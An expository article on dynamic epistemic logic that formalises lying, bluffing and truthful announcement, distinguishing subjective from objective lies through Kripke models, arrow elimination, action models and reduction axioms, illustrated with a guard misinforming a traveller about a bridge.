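# Subjective and Objective Lies in Dynamic Epistemic Logic

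## Belief, truth and announcement

Dynamic epistemic logic studies how announcements, observations and other events change what agents know and believe. It has two definitions of a lie. An objective lie is a false announcement, whatever the speaker believes. A subjective lie is an announcement that the speaker believes to be false, even if it is true. A lie of one kind is usually also a lie of the other, but not always. Suppose a guard believes that a bridge is closed and tells a traveller that it is open. If the bridge has reopened without her knowledge, she has told a subjective lie but not an objective one, because what she said is true. A second guard who sincerely says the bridge is open when it is closed tells an objective lie but not a subjective one, though her statement is better described as an honest mistake.

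### Epistemic models

Logicians describe such situations with epistemic models, also called Kripke models. A model M = (S, R, V) has a set S of possible worlds, a relation R_a on those worlds for each agent a, and a valuation V that fixes which basic facts hold in each world. We can picture R_a as a set of arrows, where an a-arrow from world s to world t means that in s, agent a considers t possible. The formula B_aφ, "a believes that φ", is true at s exactly when φ is true at every world that an a-arrow from s reaches. At s, an agent is unsure whether φ when some of her arrows from s lead to worlds where φ is true and others to worlds where it is false.

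Let p be "the bridge is open", and take two worlds, *open* and *closed*. The guard a has an arrow from each world to *closed*. The traveller b, who doesn't know whether the bridge is open, has arrows from each world to both. If *open* is the actual world, then p and B_a¬p are both true. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011), a preprint that works out a full logic of lying, models an agent who wrongly believes p with arrows from each world to the one where p is true.

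The same arrows also determine beliefs about beliefs. In both worlds of this model, the guard thinks the bridge is closed, so the traveller believes that she thinks it is closed, which would undermine her plan. Representing a traveller who does not know what the guard thinks requires a model with more worlds.

Three conditions on the arrows give the usual logic of belief, KD45:

- Seriality: at least one arrow leaves every world. Beliefs are then consistent: B_aφ → ¬B_a¬φ.
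- Transitivity: if arrows lead from s to t and from t to u, one also leads from s to u. The agent then believes that she believes what she believes: B_aφ → B_aB_aφ.
- Euclideanness: if arrows lead from s to both t and u, one also leads from t to u. The agent then recognises what she does not believe: ¬B_aφ → B_a¬B_aφ.

The guard's arrows meet all three conditions, but her beliefs can still be false. Ruling out false beliefs takes a further condition, reflexivity, which requires every world to have an arrow to itself, so that the agent never excludes the world she is actually in. Adding reflexivity to the other conditions makes the arrows an equivalence relation and gives S5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) calls S5 the common logic of knowledge, as KD45 is the common logic of belief. In S5, K_a ("a knows that") customarily replaces B_a, and K_aφ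 → φ is always true.

Both logics idealise agents by assuming that they believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Agents can therefore have false beliefs, but they cannot make mistakes in inference. Van Ditmarsch explicitly leaves such mistakes to theories of bounded rationality.

### Announcements that delete worlds

The first dynamic epistemic logic was public announcement logic, which Jan Plaza published in 1989. In this logic, every agent receives each announcement, and it is common knowledge that they all have. The agents also trust announcements completely, so on hearing φ they discard every possibility in which φ is false.

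The formula [!φ]ψ means "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". Its truth condition is:

M, s ⊨ [!φ]ψ if and only if M, s ⊨ φ implies M|φ, s ⊨ ψ

Here M|φ is the model that remains after state elimination, which deletes every world where φ is false, along with the arrows to and from those worlds. For the traveller alone, the starting model has two worlds, *open* and *closed*, with arrows from each world to both worlds, so at *open* he believes neither p nor ¬p. Announcing p deletes *closed* and leaves *open* with only an arrow to itself, so the traveller now believes p. The formula ¬B_bp ∧ ¬B_b¬p ∧ [!p]B_bp is therefore true at *open* in the starting model.

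There is a way to get this result without drawing the second model. A reduction axiom is an equivalence that rewrites a statement about beliefs after an announcement as one about beliefs before it. For belief the axiom is:

[!φ]B_bψ ↔ (φ → B_b[!φ]ψ)

If φ and ψ are both p, the right-hand side becomes p → B_b[!p]p. A second axiom reduces [!p]p to p → p, a tautology, which everyone believes. Hence [!p]B_bp holds in every model. Applying such axioms repeatedly removes all the announcement operators from a formula of the basic language, which is how logicians usually prove that the logic is complete.

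The method can also track what several people know at once. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Ann and Bob each hold a card that is red or white and see only their own, so there are four possible worlds. Ann truthfully tells Bob that her card is red, which eliminates the two worlds where it is white. Bob now knows both cards, Ann still doesn't know his, and each knows this about the other.

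Ann's statement is true, as this logic requires. If φ is false at the actual world, deleting the ¬φ-worlds would delete the actual world too. The truth condition then makes [!φ]ψ true for every ψ, even a contradiction, so it can't be used to work out what a listener would believe after hearing a falsehood. State elimination also preserves S5, so if everyone starts with knowledge, no announcement can leave anyone with a false belief. Lying is then impossible, as Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang observe in *True Lies* (2016). The usual remedy, which goes back to Gerbrandy and Groeneveld (1997), is to delete arrows and keep the worlds. *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) points to a practical advantage of keeping them, since one can still check whether a formula is true at a world that state elimination would have removed.

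State elimination does apply to the first guard's lie, because her statement is true. The statement therefore counts as a "truthful" public announcement, the same event as an honest report that the bridge is open. The update deletes *closed*, and the traveller correctly comes to believe p. But the guard's only arrow from *open* led to *closed*, so she now has none, and an agent with no arrows believes everything, including both p and ¬p. Van Ditmarsch uses the mirrored version of this example to show that a public announcement can turn a KD45 model into one that is not KD45. Deleting worlds preserves transitivity and Euclideanness, but may not preserve seriality.

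A real guard would still believe afterwards that the bridge is closed. Modeling this requires operators that take account of who is speaking and what she believes.

### Six cases

Van Ditmarsch calls an announcement of φ truthful if the speaker believes φ, lying if she believes ¬φ, and bluffing if she believes neither. In KD45 exactly one of these cases holds, since consistency excludes believing both φ and ¬φ. "Truthful" here means honest, so a truthful announcement can be false, which he concedes stretches ordinary usage.

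Van Ditmarsch considers other ways to draw these distinctions. If a speaker bluffed whenever she did not believe φ, every lie would also be a bluff. A lie could also require that the listener consider φ possible, or that the speaker believe he does. Van Ditmarsch leaves such requirements out because a speaker may not know whether they hold, and people still call what she says a lie. He also leaves out the intention to deceive. This is a larger omission, since he includes it when he first explains what a lie is, but the belief conditions can still be quite useful without it.

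Each of the three attitudes can occur with φ true or with φ false, which makes six cases.

| Case | Condition | Objective lie? | Subjective lie? | Possible in S5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest truth | φ ∧ B_aφ | no | no | yes |
| Honest mistake | ¬φ ∧ B_aφ | yes | no | no |
| Accidentally true lie | φ ∧ B_a¬φ | no | yes | no |
| Plain lie | ¬φ ∧ B_a¬φ | yes | yes | yes |
| True bluff | φ ∧ ¬B_aφ ∧ ¬B_a¬φ | no | no | yes |
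| False bluff | ¬φ ∧ ¬B_aφ ∧ ¬B_a¬φ | yes | no | yes |

In the last column, K_a replaces B_a. Each kind of announcement has a precondition, a formula that must hold for the announcement to take place. An objective lie has the precondition ¬φ, so it covers honest mistakes, plain lies and false bluffs. A subjective lie has the precondition B_a¬φ and covers plain lies and accidentally true ones.

All six cases can occur in a single KD45 model, which is the larger model that the story needed. It has six worlds, one for each combination of bridge (open or closed) and guard (thinks it is open, thinks it is closed, or is unsure). From any world where the guard thinks the bridge is open or thinks it is closed, her only arrow leads to the world where she has the same belief and it is true. From each world where she is unsure, she has arrows to both of the worlds where she is unsure. The traveller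 has arrows from every world to every world, so he knows neither whether the bridge is open nor what the guard thinks.

S5 rules out two of the six worlds. Suppose that φ ∧ K_a¬φ were true at some world s. Then φ would be false at every world that a's arrows reach from s. Arrows in S5 are reflexive, so s is one of those worlds, and φ would be both true and false there. The same argument with φ and ¬φ exchanged rules out the honest mistake, ¬φ ∧ K_aφ. The argument uses only reflexivity, so it still holds if the other conditions of S5 are weakened. In a logic of knowledge, the formula for an accidentally true lie is therefore false at every world of every model. In KD45 the corresponding formula, φ ∧ B_a¬φ, is satisfiable, and the guard at the bridge satisfies it.

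Van Ditmarsch's example of a listener who cannot tell whether the speaker is truthful, lying or bluffing needs only four worlds. These match the four rows that S5 allows in the table, because the speaker may be ignorant but never has a false belief.

This restriction matters in practice. Van Ditmarsch noted in 2011 that the successful applications of epistemic logic in artificial intelligence typically dealt with knowledge, not belief. The assumption that liars know the truth is still in use. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026), which connects dynamic epistemic logic with logics that tolerate contradictions, analyses a lie told by a speaker named Cath and assumes that she knows her statement to be false. This assumption is harmless for many stories, but it excludes a liar who only believes her statement to be false.

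### Where the terms come from

The labels "subjective" and "objective" entered this literature through puzzles about islands where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Liu and Wang (2013) define a type of speaker by the precondition under which she can announce φ. HSE's *Динамическая эпистемическая логика для «Рыцарей» и «Лжецов»* (2017), a Russian handout based on their paper, lists the definitions. A truth-teller i can announce φ when φ is true, and a liar i can announce it when φ is false. A subjective truth-teller must know that φ is true (K_iφ), and a subjective liar must know that it is false (K_i¬φ). A cautious liar must know both that φ is false and that not everyone in the group knows it.

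The subjective types in this scheme are defined in terms of knowledge. Since K_i¬φ implies ¬φ, Liu and Wang's subjective liar says only false things. Unlike the objective liar, she says nothing when she does not know whether φ is true, and she can never be in the guard's position. Replacing K_i with B_i gives the subjective lie as defined above and allows the speaker to be wrong about φ.

Van Ditmarsch's preprint uses different terms for a related distinction, between an outside observer lying to the agents in the model and one agent in the model lying to another. The outside observer has no false beliefs, so it lies whenever it says something false, and only then. In *Lying, Deception and Strategic Omission*, a doctoral thesis in cognitive science, Icard (2019) connects the two sets of terms, crediting van Ditmarsch with modelling both objective and subjective truth-tellers and liars.

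The objective lie seems to have begun as a simplification more than as a rival theory of lying. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues start from Augustine's view that a liar says what she believes is false in order to deceive. They then leave the speaker out of the model, so they need not represent her intention or separate what she knows from what she believes. Ågotnes and colleagues likewise admit that calling every false announcement a lie departs from the traditional view.

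Philosophers use "subjective" and "objective" a little differently. The philosophers Wiegmann and Viebahn describe as traditional the definition that A lies to B if A asserts something to B that A believes to be false. They call this the subjective view, and it matches the logicians' subjective lie. The philosophers' objective view, however, differs from the logicians' objective lie. Icard explains that John and Angelo Turri proposed in 2015 that the content of a lie must be false as well as believed false, so only the plain lie in the table counts as a lie. An honest mistake is not a lie on either philosophical view. Van Ditmarsch has some sympathy for the idea behind the objective view: a person who lies that p and later discovers that p was true could say, with some justification, that she had not really been lying.

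The phrase "true lie" is even more confusing because it has two unrelated meanings. Many philosophers use it for what the first guard told, a subjective lie whose content was true all along. Ågotnes and colleagues use it for an announcement that is false when someone makes it but true afterwards, because the announcement itself changed what people believe. Logicians still use this second sense, as in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* and *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026). The terms "accidentally true lie" and "lie that becomes true" distinguish the two. No announcement can be both, since its content would have to be both true and false before the speaker made it.

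## Announcing what is false: the speaker outside the model

The simplest logic of lying represents the listeners and their beliefs but not the speaker. It uses the objective definition, which counts an announcement of φ as a lie whenever φ is false. This definition needs an update that can handle false announcements.

In a model with only the traveller, there are two worlds, *open* and *closed*, and each has arrows to both. The bridge is closed, but somebody tells him that it is open. State elimination would delete *closed*, the actual world, and it never creates a false belief in a model where all beliefs were correct. A deceived traveller has ruled out the actual world, so the update has to keep *closed* but remove its arrow to itself.

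### Deleting arrows

Arrow elimination keeps every world and deletes the arrows that lead to worlds where the announcement is false. The new model is M^φ = (S, R^φ, V), which has the same worlds and basic facts as M but new arrows for each agent a:

R_a^φ = R_a ∩ (S × ⟦φ⟧)

Here ⟦φ⟧ is the set of worlds where φ is true in M. An arrow from s to t survives exactly when φ is true at t, whether or not φ is true at s.

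The traveller starts with four arrows. When he hears p, "the bridge is open", he loses the two that lead to *closed* and keeps the two that lead to *open*. At *closed*, the actual world, he now believes p although p is false. The new model still meets the three conditions of KD45, so his beliefs are consistent and introspective. It is no longer an S5 model, because *closed* has lost the arrow to itself.

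Gerbrandy and Groeneveld called this a conscious update and proposed it independently of Plaza's public announcements. Their version used non-well-founded sets, which can contain themselves. *Bisimulations on Planet Kripke* (Gerbrandy, 1999) explains that these sets make it easier to define operations that change models. The version with arrows is a later simplification.

The update is also called "believed public announcement", because listeners accept the announcement whether or not it is true. If the announcement is about a basic fact such as p, they always end up believing it. Gerbrandy showed that this can fail for other sentences, including some about the listener's own beliefs.

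### One update, two preconditions

Let ‡φ be the announcement of φ with arrow elimination, so that [‡φ]ψ is true at s in M exactly when ψ is true at s in M^φ. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call this a manipulative update and divide it into a truthful announcement, !φ, and a lie, ¡φ. In terms of arrow elimination, the truth conditions are:

M, s ⊨ [!φ]ψ if and only if M, s ⊨ φ implies M^φ, s ⊨ ψ

M, s ⊨ [¡φ]ψ if and only if M, s ⊨ ¬φ implies M^φ, s ⊨ ψ

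The operator ¡φ is the objective lie. It and !φ replace M with the same model and differ only in their preconditions. The same words therefore change the traveller's beliefs in the same way, and the state of the bridge determines whether they inform or deceive him.

The equivalence [‡φ]ψ ↔ [!φ]ψ ∧ [¡φ]ψ connects the two operators. At each world, one conjunct is trivially true because its precondition fails there. A speaker who announces φ can't choose between telling the truth and lying, since only one is possible at each world, although Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe ‡φ as such a choice.

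In public announcement logic, !φ stood for state elimination, and here it stands for arrow elimination. Using one symbol for both is harmless. Suppose that φ is true at s. Arrow elimination leaves the ¬φ-worlds in the model but removes all arrows to them, so from s we can reach only φ-worlds. State elimination keeps all of these worlds and the arrows between them. Since the truth of a formula at s depends only on s and the worlds we can reach from it, the two updated models are bisimilar at s and the same formulas are true there.

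Adding ‡φ to the language provides a new way to change models. It can turn a model in which everyone has knowledge into one in which someone is wrong, which no truthful announcement can do. It does not let the language describe anything new about a given model, however. Yamada (2026), in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements*, notes that epistemic logic has the same expressive power with arrow elimination, with state elimination or with no announcements.

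### How a lie looks to someone who believes it

The most important axiom for lying describes what a listener believes afterwards:

[¡φ]B_aψ ↔ (¬φ → B_a[!φ]ψ)

In words, a believes ψ after the lie that φ if and only if, provided that φ is false, a already believes that ψ would be true after a truthful announcement of φ. The operator changes from a lie on the left to a truthful announcement on the right because, as van Ditmarsch puts it, the lie appears to be the truth to the credulous person who believes it.

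We can check the axiom as follows. Suppose φ is false at s. After the lie, a believes ψ at s exactly when ψ is true in M^φ at every world her remaining arrows reach. These are the φ-worlds she considered possible before the lie. At each of them, [!φ]ψ is true in M exactly when ψ is true in M^φ. At the ¬φ-worlds she considered possible, [!φ]ψ is trivially true. So she believes ψ after the lie exactly when B_a[!φ]ψ was true before it.

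In the traveller's case, φ and ψ are both p, so the right-hand side is ¬p → B_b[!p]p. Since [!p]p is a tautology, he believes p after the lie, whatever he believed before. If the right-hand side had ¡ in place of !, it would contain [¡p]p, which reduces to ¬p → p and is therefore equivalent to p. The traveller would then believe p after the lie only if he had believed it already. By the same reasoning, he would always come to believe ¬p, as a listener would who knew he was hearing a lie and concluded that the bridge was closed.

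If a second traveller, c, hears the same lie, the two also come to share a false belief. They have common belief that ψ if both believe ψ, both believe that they both believe it, and so on. In the model, ψ must be true at every world reachable by following one or more of their arrows in any order. After the lie, these paths lead only to φ-worlds, so the travellers commonly believe that the bridge is open. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give a further reduction axiom for this case.

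All of this assumes that the listeners trust the speaker. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also analyse a game in which they do not, a version of Liar's Dice played with a coin. Player a sees how the coin has landed and player b does not. Player a wins if it is heads. She can announce tails and lose her stake, or announce heads and raise it, after which b either gives up or pays to see the coin. In equilibrium, a announces heads every time the coin shows heads and a third of the time when it shows tails. When she announces heads, b pays to see the coin two times out of three.

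Because b knows that a might be lying, the paper doesn't use ¡φ for a's false announcements. It uses an update that leaves b's beliefs about the coin unchanged, but concedes that this is too crude. Given a's strategy, hearing "heads" should raise the probability b assigns to heads from one half to three quarters, and a logic of plain belief cannot represent that change.

### Rewriting formulas until the lies are gone

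The other reduction axioms for lying are simpler. For any basic fact q:

- [¡φ]q ↔ (¬φ → q)
- [¡φ]¬ψ ↔ (¬φ → ¬[¡φ]ψ)
- [¡φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([¡φ]ψ ∧ [¡φ]χ)

The first axiom holds because an announcement does not change basic facts. The others move the announcement operator past negation and conjunction, as the belief axiom moves it past B_a. The axioms for truthful announcements have the same form, but with φ instead of ¬φ as the condition.

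As in public announcement logic, applying these axioms repeatedly, starting with the innermost announcements, turns a formula into an equivalent formula of ordinary epistemic logic. If the original formula is valid, so is the new one, and the ordinary logic can prove it because its proof system is complete. We can then use the reduction axioms to derive the original formula from the new one.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use this argument to show that their system is complete for K, the class of all models. Van Ditmarsch also states the result for K45, which requires the arrows to be transitive and Euclidean but not necessarily serial. Arrow elimination preserves both conditions. For example, if there are arrows from s to t and from t to u after the announcement, then φ was true at u, so the arrow from s to u remains too. The argument for Euclideanness is similar.

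### Listeners who already believe the opposite

The announcement may not preserve seriality, the remaining condition of KD45. Suppose the traveller has seen the barrier on the bridge and believes the bridge is closed, so that his only arrow from each world leads to *closed*. If somebody tells him that it is open, he loses all his arrows and so believes everything.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that this happens to exactly those listeners who believed the opposite of the announcement. With ⊥ for a contradiction, the result is:

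[‡φ]B_a⊥ ↔ B_a¬φ

The proof uses the belief axioms for !φ and ¡φ, whose right-hand sides differ only in their conditions, φ and ¬φ. Since one of these conditions always holds, [‡φ]B_aψ is equivalent to B_a[!φ]ψ. If ψ is ⊥, this becomes B_a[!φ]⊥. A truthful announcement of φ is impossible exactly when φ is false, so [!φ]⊥ is equivalent to ¬φ, and B_a¬φ follows.

The proof does not depend on φ being false. A true announcement has the same effect on a listener who wrongly believes the opposite, so the problem comes from how listeners accept information and would arise even if nobody lied. The same problem makes a successful lie hard to undo. Once the traveller has been persuaded that the bridge is open, his only arrow leads to *open*. If an honest person then tells him it is closed, he loses that arrow too, and no later announcement can give him a new one, because arrow elimination never adds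 arrows. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* uses events that can also change facts to represent recovery from lies and mistakes.

One listener's firm belief can affect what others believe about him. Suppose b is unsure whether the bridge is open but thinks that c believes it is closed. After both hear that it is open, b's own beliefs are still consistent, but he now believes that c believes everything.

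For this reason the proof system can't include the KD45 axiom that beliefs are consistent. If it did, ¬B_a⊥ would be a theorem, and so would [‡φ]¬B_a⊥, because theorems remain true after every announcement. By the result above, the latter is equivalent to ¬B_a¬φ. If φ is ⊥, we get ¬B_a¬⊥, which means that agent a doesn't believe the tautology ¬⊥. But every agent in these logics believes every tautology, so the system would contradict itself.

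Van Ditmarsch and colleagues see their result as vindicating the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that constant political lying destroys people's sense of what is real. The comparison is fairly loose, since Arendt described people who refuse to believe anything, whereas the listeners in this logic end up believing everything. Logicians usually avoid this outcome by letting listeners either reject an announcement that contradicts their beliefs or revise those beliefs.

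### Action models

Another way to represent a lie is to describe the announcement separately from the situation in which someone makes it. Baltag, Moss and Solecki proposed modeling events much like possible worlds. An action model A = (E, R, pre) has a set E of events, a relation R_a on those events for each agent a, and a function pre that assigns each event a precondition. An a-arrow from event e to event f means that when e happens, a considers it possible that f is happening.

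To update an epistemic model M with an action model A, we combine them into a new model, M ⊗ A:

- Its worlds are the pairs (s, e) where s is a world of M, e is an event of A, and pre(e) is true at s.
- An a-arrow leads from (s, e) to (t, f) if one leads from s to t in M and another from e to f in A.
- A basic fact is true at (s, e) if it was true at s.

The new actual world is the old actual world paired with the event that really happened. Some versions also let an event change the basic facts.

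A truthful public announcement of φ needs only one event. Its precondition is φ, and every agent has an arrow from it to itself. Combining this event with a model keeps the φ-worlds and drops the others, as state elimination does. If the announcement is a lie, φ is false at the actual world, so the update drops that world too.

Modelling a lie requires two events, because what happens differs from what the listeners think is happening. The action model has an event ¡ with precondition ¬φ and an event ! with precondition φ. From both events, every listener's only arrow leads to !, so the listeners take whichever event occurs to be a truthful announcement.

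We can apply this to the traveller's model, with p as the announcement and *closed* as the actual world. The event ¡ can happen only at *closed* and the event ! only at *open*, so the new model has two worlds, (*closed*, ¡) and (*open*, !). In the old model, the traveller had arrows from each world to both worlds, but his arrows between events lead only to !. His arrows from both new worlds therefore lead only to (*open*, !). The actual world is now (*closed*, ¡), where he wrongly believes that the bridge is open.

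Arrow elimination gave the same result, and the two methods always agree. Every world satisfies either φ or ¬φ, so it occurs in exactly one pair. The new arrows lead only to pairs containing !, which are the pairs with φ-worlds.

Action models also explain where the axiom for lying comes from. They have a general reduction axiom, in which [A, e]ψ means "after event e of action model A, ψ is true":

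[A, e]B_aψ ↔ (pre(e) → ⋀ B_a[A, f]ψ)

The symbol ⋀ stands for a conjunction with one part for each event f that a's arrows reach from e. An agent thus believes ψ after an event if she already believes that ψ would be true after every event she might take it to be. The precondition of ¡ is ¬φ, and a's only arrow from ¡ leads to !, so the conjunction is just B_a[!φ]ψ. Substituting these gives the axiom for lying, [¡φ]B_aψ ↔ (¬φ → B_a[!φ]ψ).

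### A speaker who cannot be wrong

The precondition ¬φ does not mention a speaker, but it exactly fits an omniscient one outside the model. Van Ditmarsch compares this speaker to a person looking at a diagram of the model, who can see every world and which one is actual. He also compares the source of true announcements to a god and the source of false ones to the devil.

To make the comparison precise, Van Ditmarsch adds an agent g whose only arrow from each world leads back to that world, so g believes φ exactly when φ is true. The precondition for g to lie, B_g¬φ, is therefore equivalent to ¬φ, and the precondition for g to be truthful is equivalent to φ. He shows that lies told by g have the same effects as ¡φ, as long as the formulas involved contain no announcements.

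Since g is never wrong, it cannot make honest mistakes or tell accidentally true lies. It cannot bluff either, because bluffing requires believing neither φ nor ¬φ, and g believes whichever is true. Of the six cases in the earlier table, only the honest truth and the plain lie remain. An ordinary S5 speaker can also bluff, because she may not know whether φ is true.

For a speaker like g, it makes no difference whether we define a lie by what is false or by what the speaker believes to be false. One version of *On the Logic of Lying* uses Augustine's definition, while in another van Ditmarsch and colleagues also require the statement to be untrue. Both definitions lead to the same operator because g's beliefs are always correct.

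Ågotnes and colleagues show what this simplification leaves out. They first write a successful lie from a to b as:

B_a¬φ → [B_aφ]B_bB_aφ

Here the plain brackets stand for an announcement with arrow elimination. If a believes that φ is false, then after an announcement that she believes φ, b believes that she does. Removing the speaker leaves ¬φ → [φ]B_bφ. They call the first formula more precise, but note that it is common, if not customary, to leave out the source of the lie. Leaving it out loses nothing when the speaker is all-seeing, since ¬φ and B_a¬φ are then equivalent. They are not equivalent for a human guard, so the second formula also applies when she honestly believes that the closed bridge is open.

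## Announcing what one believes false: the speaker inside the model

A guard who can be wrong about the bridge needs arrows of her own. Van Ditmarsch's agent announcement logic provides them by making the speaker one of the agents in the model. She addresses all the others at once, and any of them can speak next, so the same agent can lie in one turn and be fooled in the next.

### Three operators and one update

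The logic has an operator for each of the three attitudes a speaker can have towards what she says:

- [!_aφ]ψ: ψ is true after a truthfully announces φ. The precondition is B_aφ.
- [¡_aφ]ψ: ψ is true after a lies that φ. The precondition is B_a¬φ.
- [¡!_aφ]ψ: ψ is true after a bluffs that φ. The precondition is ¬(B_aφ ∨ B_a¬φ).

The operator ¡_aφ is the subjective lie. FIPA-ACL, a standard language for messages between software agents, has the same precondition as truthful announcements. As *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) explains, an agent may inform another only of what it believes, so every well-formed assertion is sincere. Modeling lies requires relaxing that precondition, as the other two operators do.

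Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020), in *Editors’ Review and Introduction*, distinguish lies from bluffs by what would surprise the speaker. Suppose you say that John is married. If you are lying, you will be surprised to learn that he is married, because you believed he wasn't. Neither answer will surprise you if you are bluffing, because you had no belief either way. In the model, a liar has arrows only to worlds where her statement is false, while a bluffer has arrows both to worlds where it is true and to worlds where it is false.

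All three announcements change the model in the same way. The new model M_a^φ has the same worlds and basic facts as M, with these arrows:

R'_a = R_a

R'_b = R_b ∩ (S × ⟦B_aφ⟧) for every other agent b

The speaker keeps all her arrows. Each listener keeps only the arrows that lead to worlds where the speaker believes φ. The truth condition for lying is then:

M, s ⊨ [¡_aφ]ψ if and only if M, s ⊨ B_a¬φ implies M_a^φ, s ⊨ ψ

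The conditions for truthful and bluffing announcements differ only in their preconditions.

Suppose a guard knows whether a bridge is open and a traveller doesn't. There are two worlds, *open* and *closed*. The guard has an arrow from each world to itself, and the traveller has arrows from each world to both. The bridge is closed, but the guard tells the traveller that it is open. She believes the bridge is open only at *open*, so he loses his two arrows to *closed* and keeps the two to *open*. At *closed*, the guard still believes that the bridge is closed, and the traveller now believes that it is open.

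The model also represents their beliefs about each other as intended. The guard's arrow from *closed* leads back to *closed*, where the traveller believes p, so she believes that she has fooled him. The traveller's arrow leads to *open*, and all arrows from there lead back to *open*, so he believes that the two of them commonly believe that the bridge is open. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge discuss increasingly demanding definitions of lying, and in the last one the liar intends to produce this belief.

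Van Ditmarsch's own example of a bluff has two more worlds, one where p is true and one where it is false, and the speaker is unsure about p in both. The listener has arrows from every world to every world. After the speaker announces p, all his arrows lead to the only world where she believes p, and p is true there. If she was unsure and p was false, he now falsely believes p, while she is still unsure. The arrows after the announcement are the same whether she was unsure about p (a bluff), knew it was false (a lie), or knew it was true (a truthful announcement).

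### Why a false announcement of "a believes φ" is not enough

Logicians can already represent an honest speaker using public announcements. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025) explains that an announcement of φ leaves open who made it, and models an announcement of φ by agent a as an announcement of K_aφ. This tells listeners more than φ alone, because they also learn that a knows φ. In a logic of belief, the corresponding formula is B_aφ.

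This works well for honest speakers. If a believes φ, then by introspection she also believes that she believes it, so all her arrows lead to worlds where B_aφ is true. Announcing B_aφ deletes none of those arrows, and it affects the listeners just as !_aφ does. The method works whether or not φ is true, so it also handles a guard who sincerely reports that a closed bridge is open.

Van Ditmarsch shows that we cannot model "a lies that φ" as an outside observer falsely announcing B_aφ, which is the objective lie ¡B_aφ from the previous section. He gives this as his main reason for developing a separate logic.

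One problem is that the precondition for an objective lie that B_aφ is only that B_aφ be false. If φ is "the bridge is open", this holds for a guard who believes the bridge is closed, but also for one who has no idea whether it is open. The operator would therefore treat bluffs as lies.

The update causes a more serious problem. In the two-world model with *closed* as the actual world, announcing B_ap deletes every arrow to *closed*, because the guard doesn't believe p there. The traveller loses the arrows he should, but arrow elimination applies to everyone in the model. The guard therefore also loses her only arrow from *closed*, which led back to *closed*, so she now believes everything, including her own lie.

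The same thing happens in every KD45 model. By the result in the previous section, announcing B_aφ makes a's beliefs inconsistent exactly when she believed B_aφ was false, that is, when B_a¬B_aφ was true. By introspection, if she does not believe φ, she believes that she does not believe it. So whenever the precondition ¬B_aφ holds, the announcement makes her beliefs inconsistent, whether she is lying or bluffing. Strengthening the precondition to B_a¬φ would exclude bluffers, but a liar's beliefs would still become inconsistent.

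The update gives wrong results only for the speaker's own beliefs. After the announcement of B_aφ, the listener's arrows lead to worlds where a believes φ, and a's arrows at those worlds are intact. *True Lies* can therefore safely use this update in its formula for a successful lie, because the formula describes only what the listener believes afterwards. To describe what the liar believes afterwards, we need an update that does not change the liar's arrows.

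### What the liar and the listener believe

Because the speaker and the listeners are affected differently, each operator has two reduction axioms for belief:

| Announcement | Listener b | Speaker a |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | [!_aφ]B_bψ ↔ (B_aφ → B_b[!_aφ]ψ) | [!_aφ]B_aψ ↔ (B_aφ → B_a[!_aφ]ψ) |
| Lying | [¡_aφ]B_bψ ↔ (B_a¬φ → B_b[!_aφ]ψ) | [¡_aφ]B_aψ ↔ (B_a¬φ → B_a[¡_aφ]ψ) |
| Bluffing | [¡!_aφ]B_bψ ↔ (¬(B_aφ ∨ B_a¬φ) → B_b[!_aφ]ψ) | [¡!_aφ]B_aψ ↔ (¬(B_aφ ∨ B_a¬φ) → B_a[¡!_aφ]ψ) |

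In the listener's column, the operator on the right is always !_a, because he takes every announcement to be truthful. In the speaker's column, the operator stays the same, because she knows which kind of announcement she is making. As van Ditmarsch puts it, the liar knows she is lying, but the dupe believes she is telling the truth.

We can check the listener's axiom for lying the same way as the axiom for the objective lie, except that the listener's remaining arrows now lead to worlds where a believes φ instead of worlds where φ is true.

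The speaker's axiom needs a different argument. Suppose B_a¬φ is true at s. Speaker a keeps all her arrows, so she believes ψ at s after the lie exactly when ψ is true in M_a^φ at every world she considered possible before. By introspection, B_a¬φ is true at all of those worlds, so the lie is possible at each of them, and [¡_aφ]ψ is true there exactly when ψ is true in M_a^φ. She therefore believes ψ at s after the lie exactly when B_a[¡_aφ]ψ is true at s before it.

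If the speaker's axiom for lying had !_a on the right instead, a liar would end up believing everything. At every world she considers possible, she believes ¬φ, so if her beliefs are consistent she could not truthfully announce φ there. The formula [!_aφ]ψ would therefore be trivially true at all of those worlds for every ψ. The attempt to use a false announcement of B_aφ fails in the same way.

With the correct axiom, a liar keeps her own belief about a basic fact. If φ is p and ψ is ¬p, the axiom's right-hand side is B_a¬p → B_a[¡_ap]¬p. The formula [¡_ap]¬p reduces to B_a¬p → ¬p, which a believes if she believes ¬p. Hence [¡_ap]B_a¬p is valid. But her beliefs about the listener usually change, because his arrows have changed at the worlds she considers possible.

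### Believing the speaker and believing what she says

An objective lie about a basic fact p always makes the listener believe p. The subjective lie is weaker in this respect, as we can see by putting p for both φ and ψ in the listener's axiom. Since [!_ap]p reduces to B_ap → p, we get:

[¡_ap]B_bp ↔ (B_a¬p → B_b(B_ap → p))

When a lies that p, b comes to believe p exactly when he already believed that if a believes p, then p is true. He must trust her judgment as well as her honesty. The update guarantees that he trusts her honesty, because it makes him believe that she believes p, but whether he trusts her judgment depends on the arrows he had before she spoke.

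In the two-world model and in van Ditmarsch's four-world one, the speaker is never wrong, so the listener trusts her judgment automatically. But the six-world model from the opening section also includes a world where the guard wrongly thinks that the bridge is open. The traveller has arrows to all six worlds. When the guard tells him that the bridge is open, he keeps only his arrows to the two worlds where she thinks so. He now believes that she thinks it is open, but it is closed in one of those worlds, so he is still unsure himself. She can deceive him about the bridge only if he doesn't consider it possible that she is mistaken in this way.

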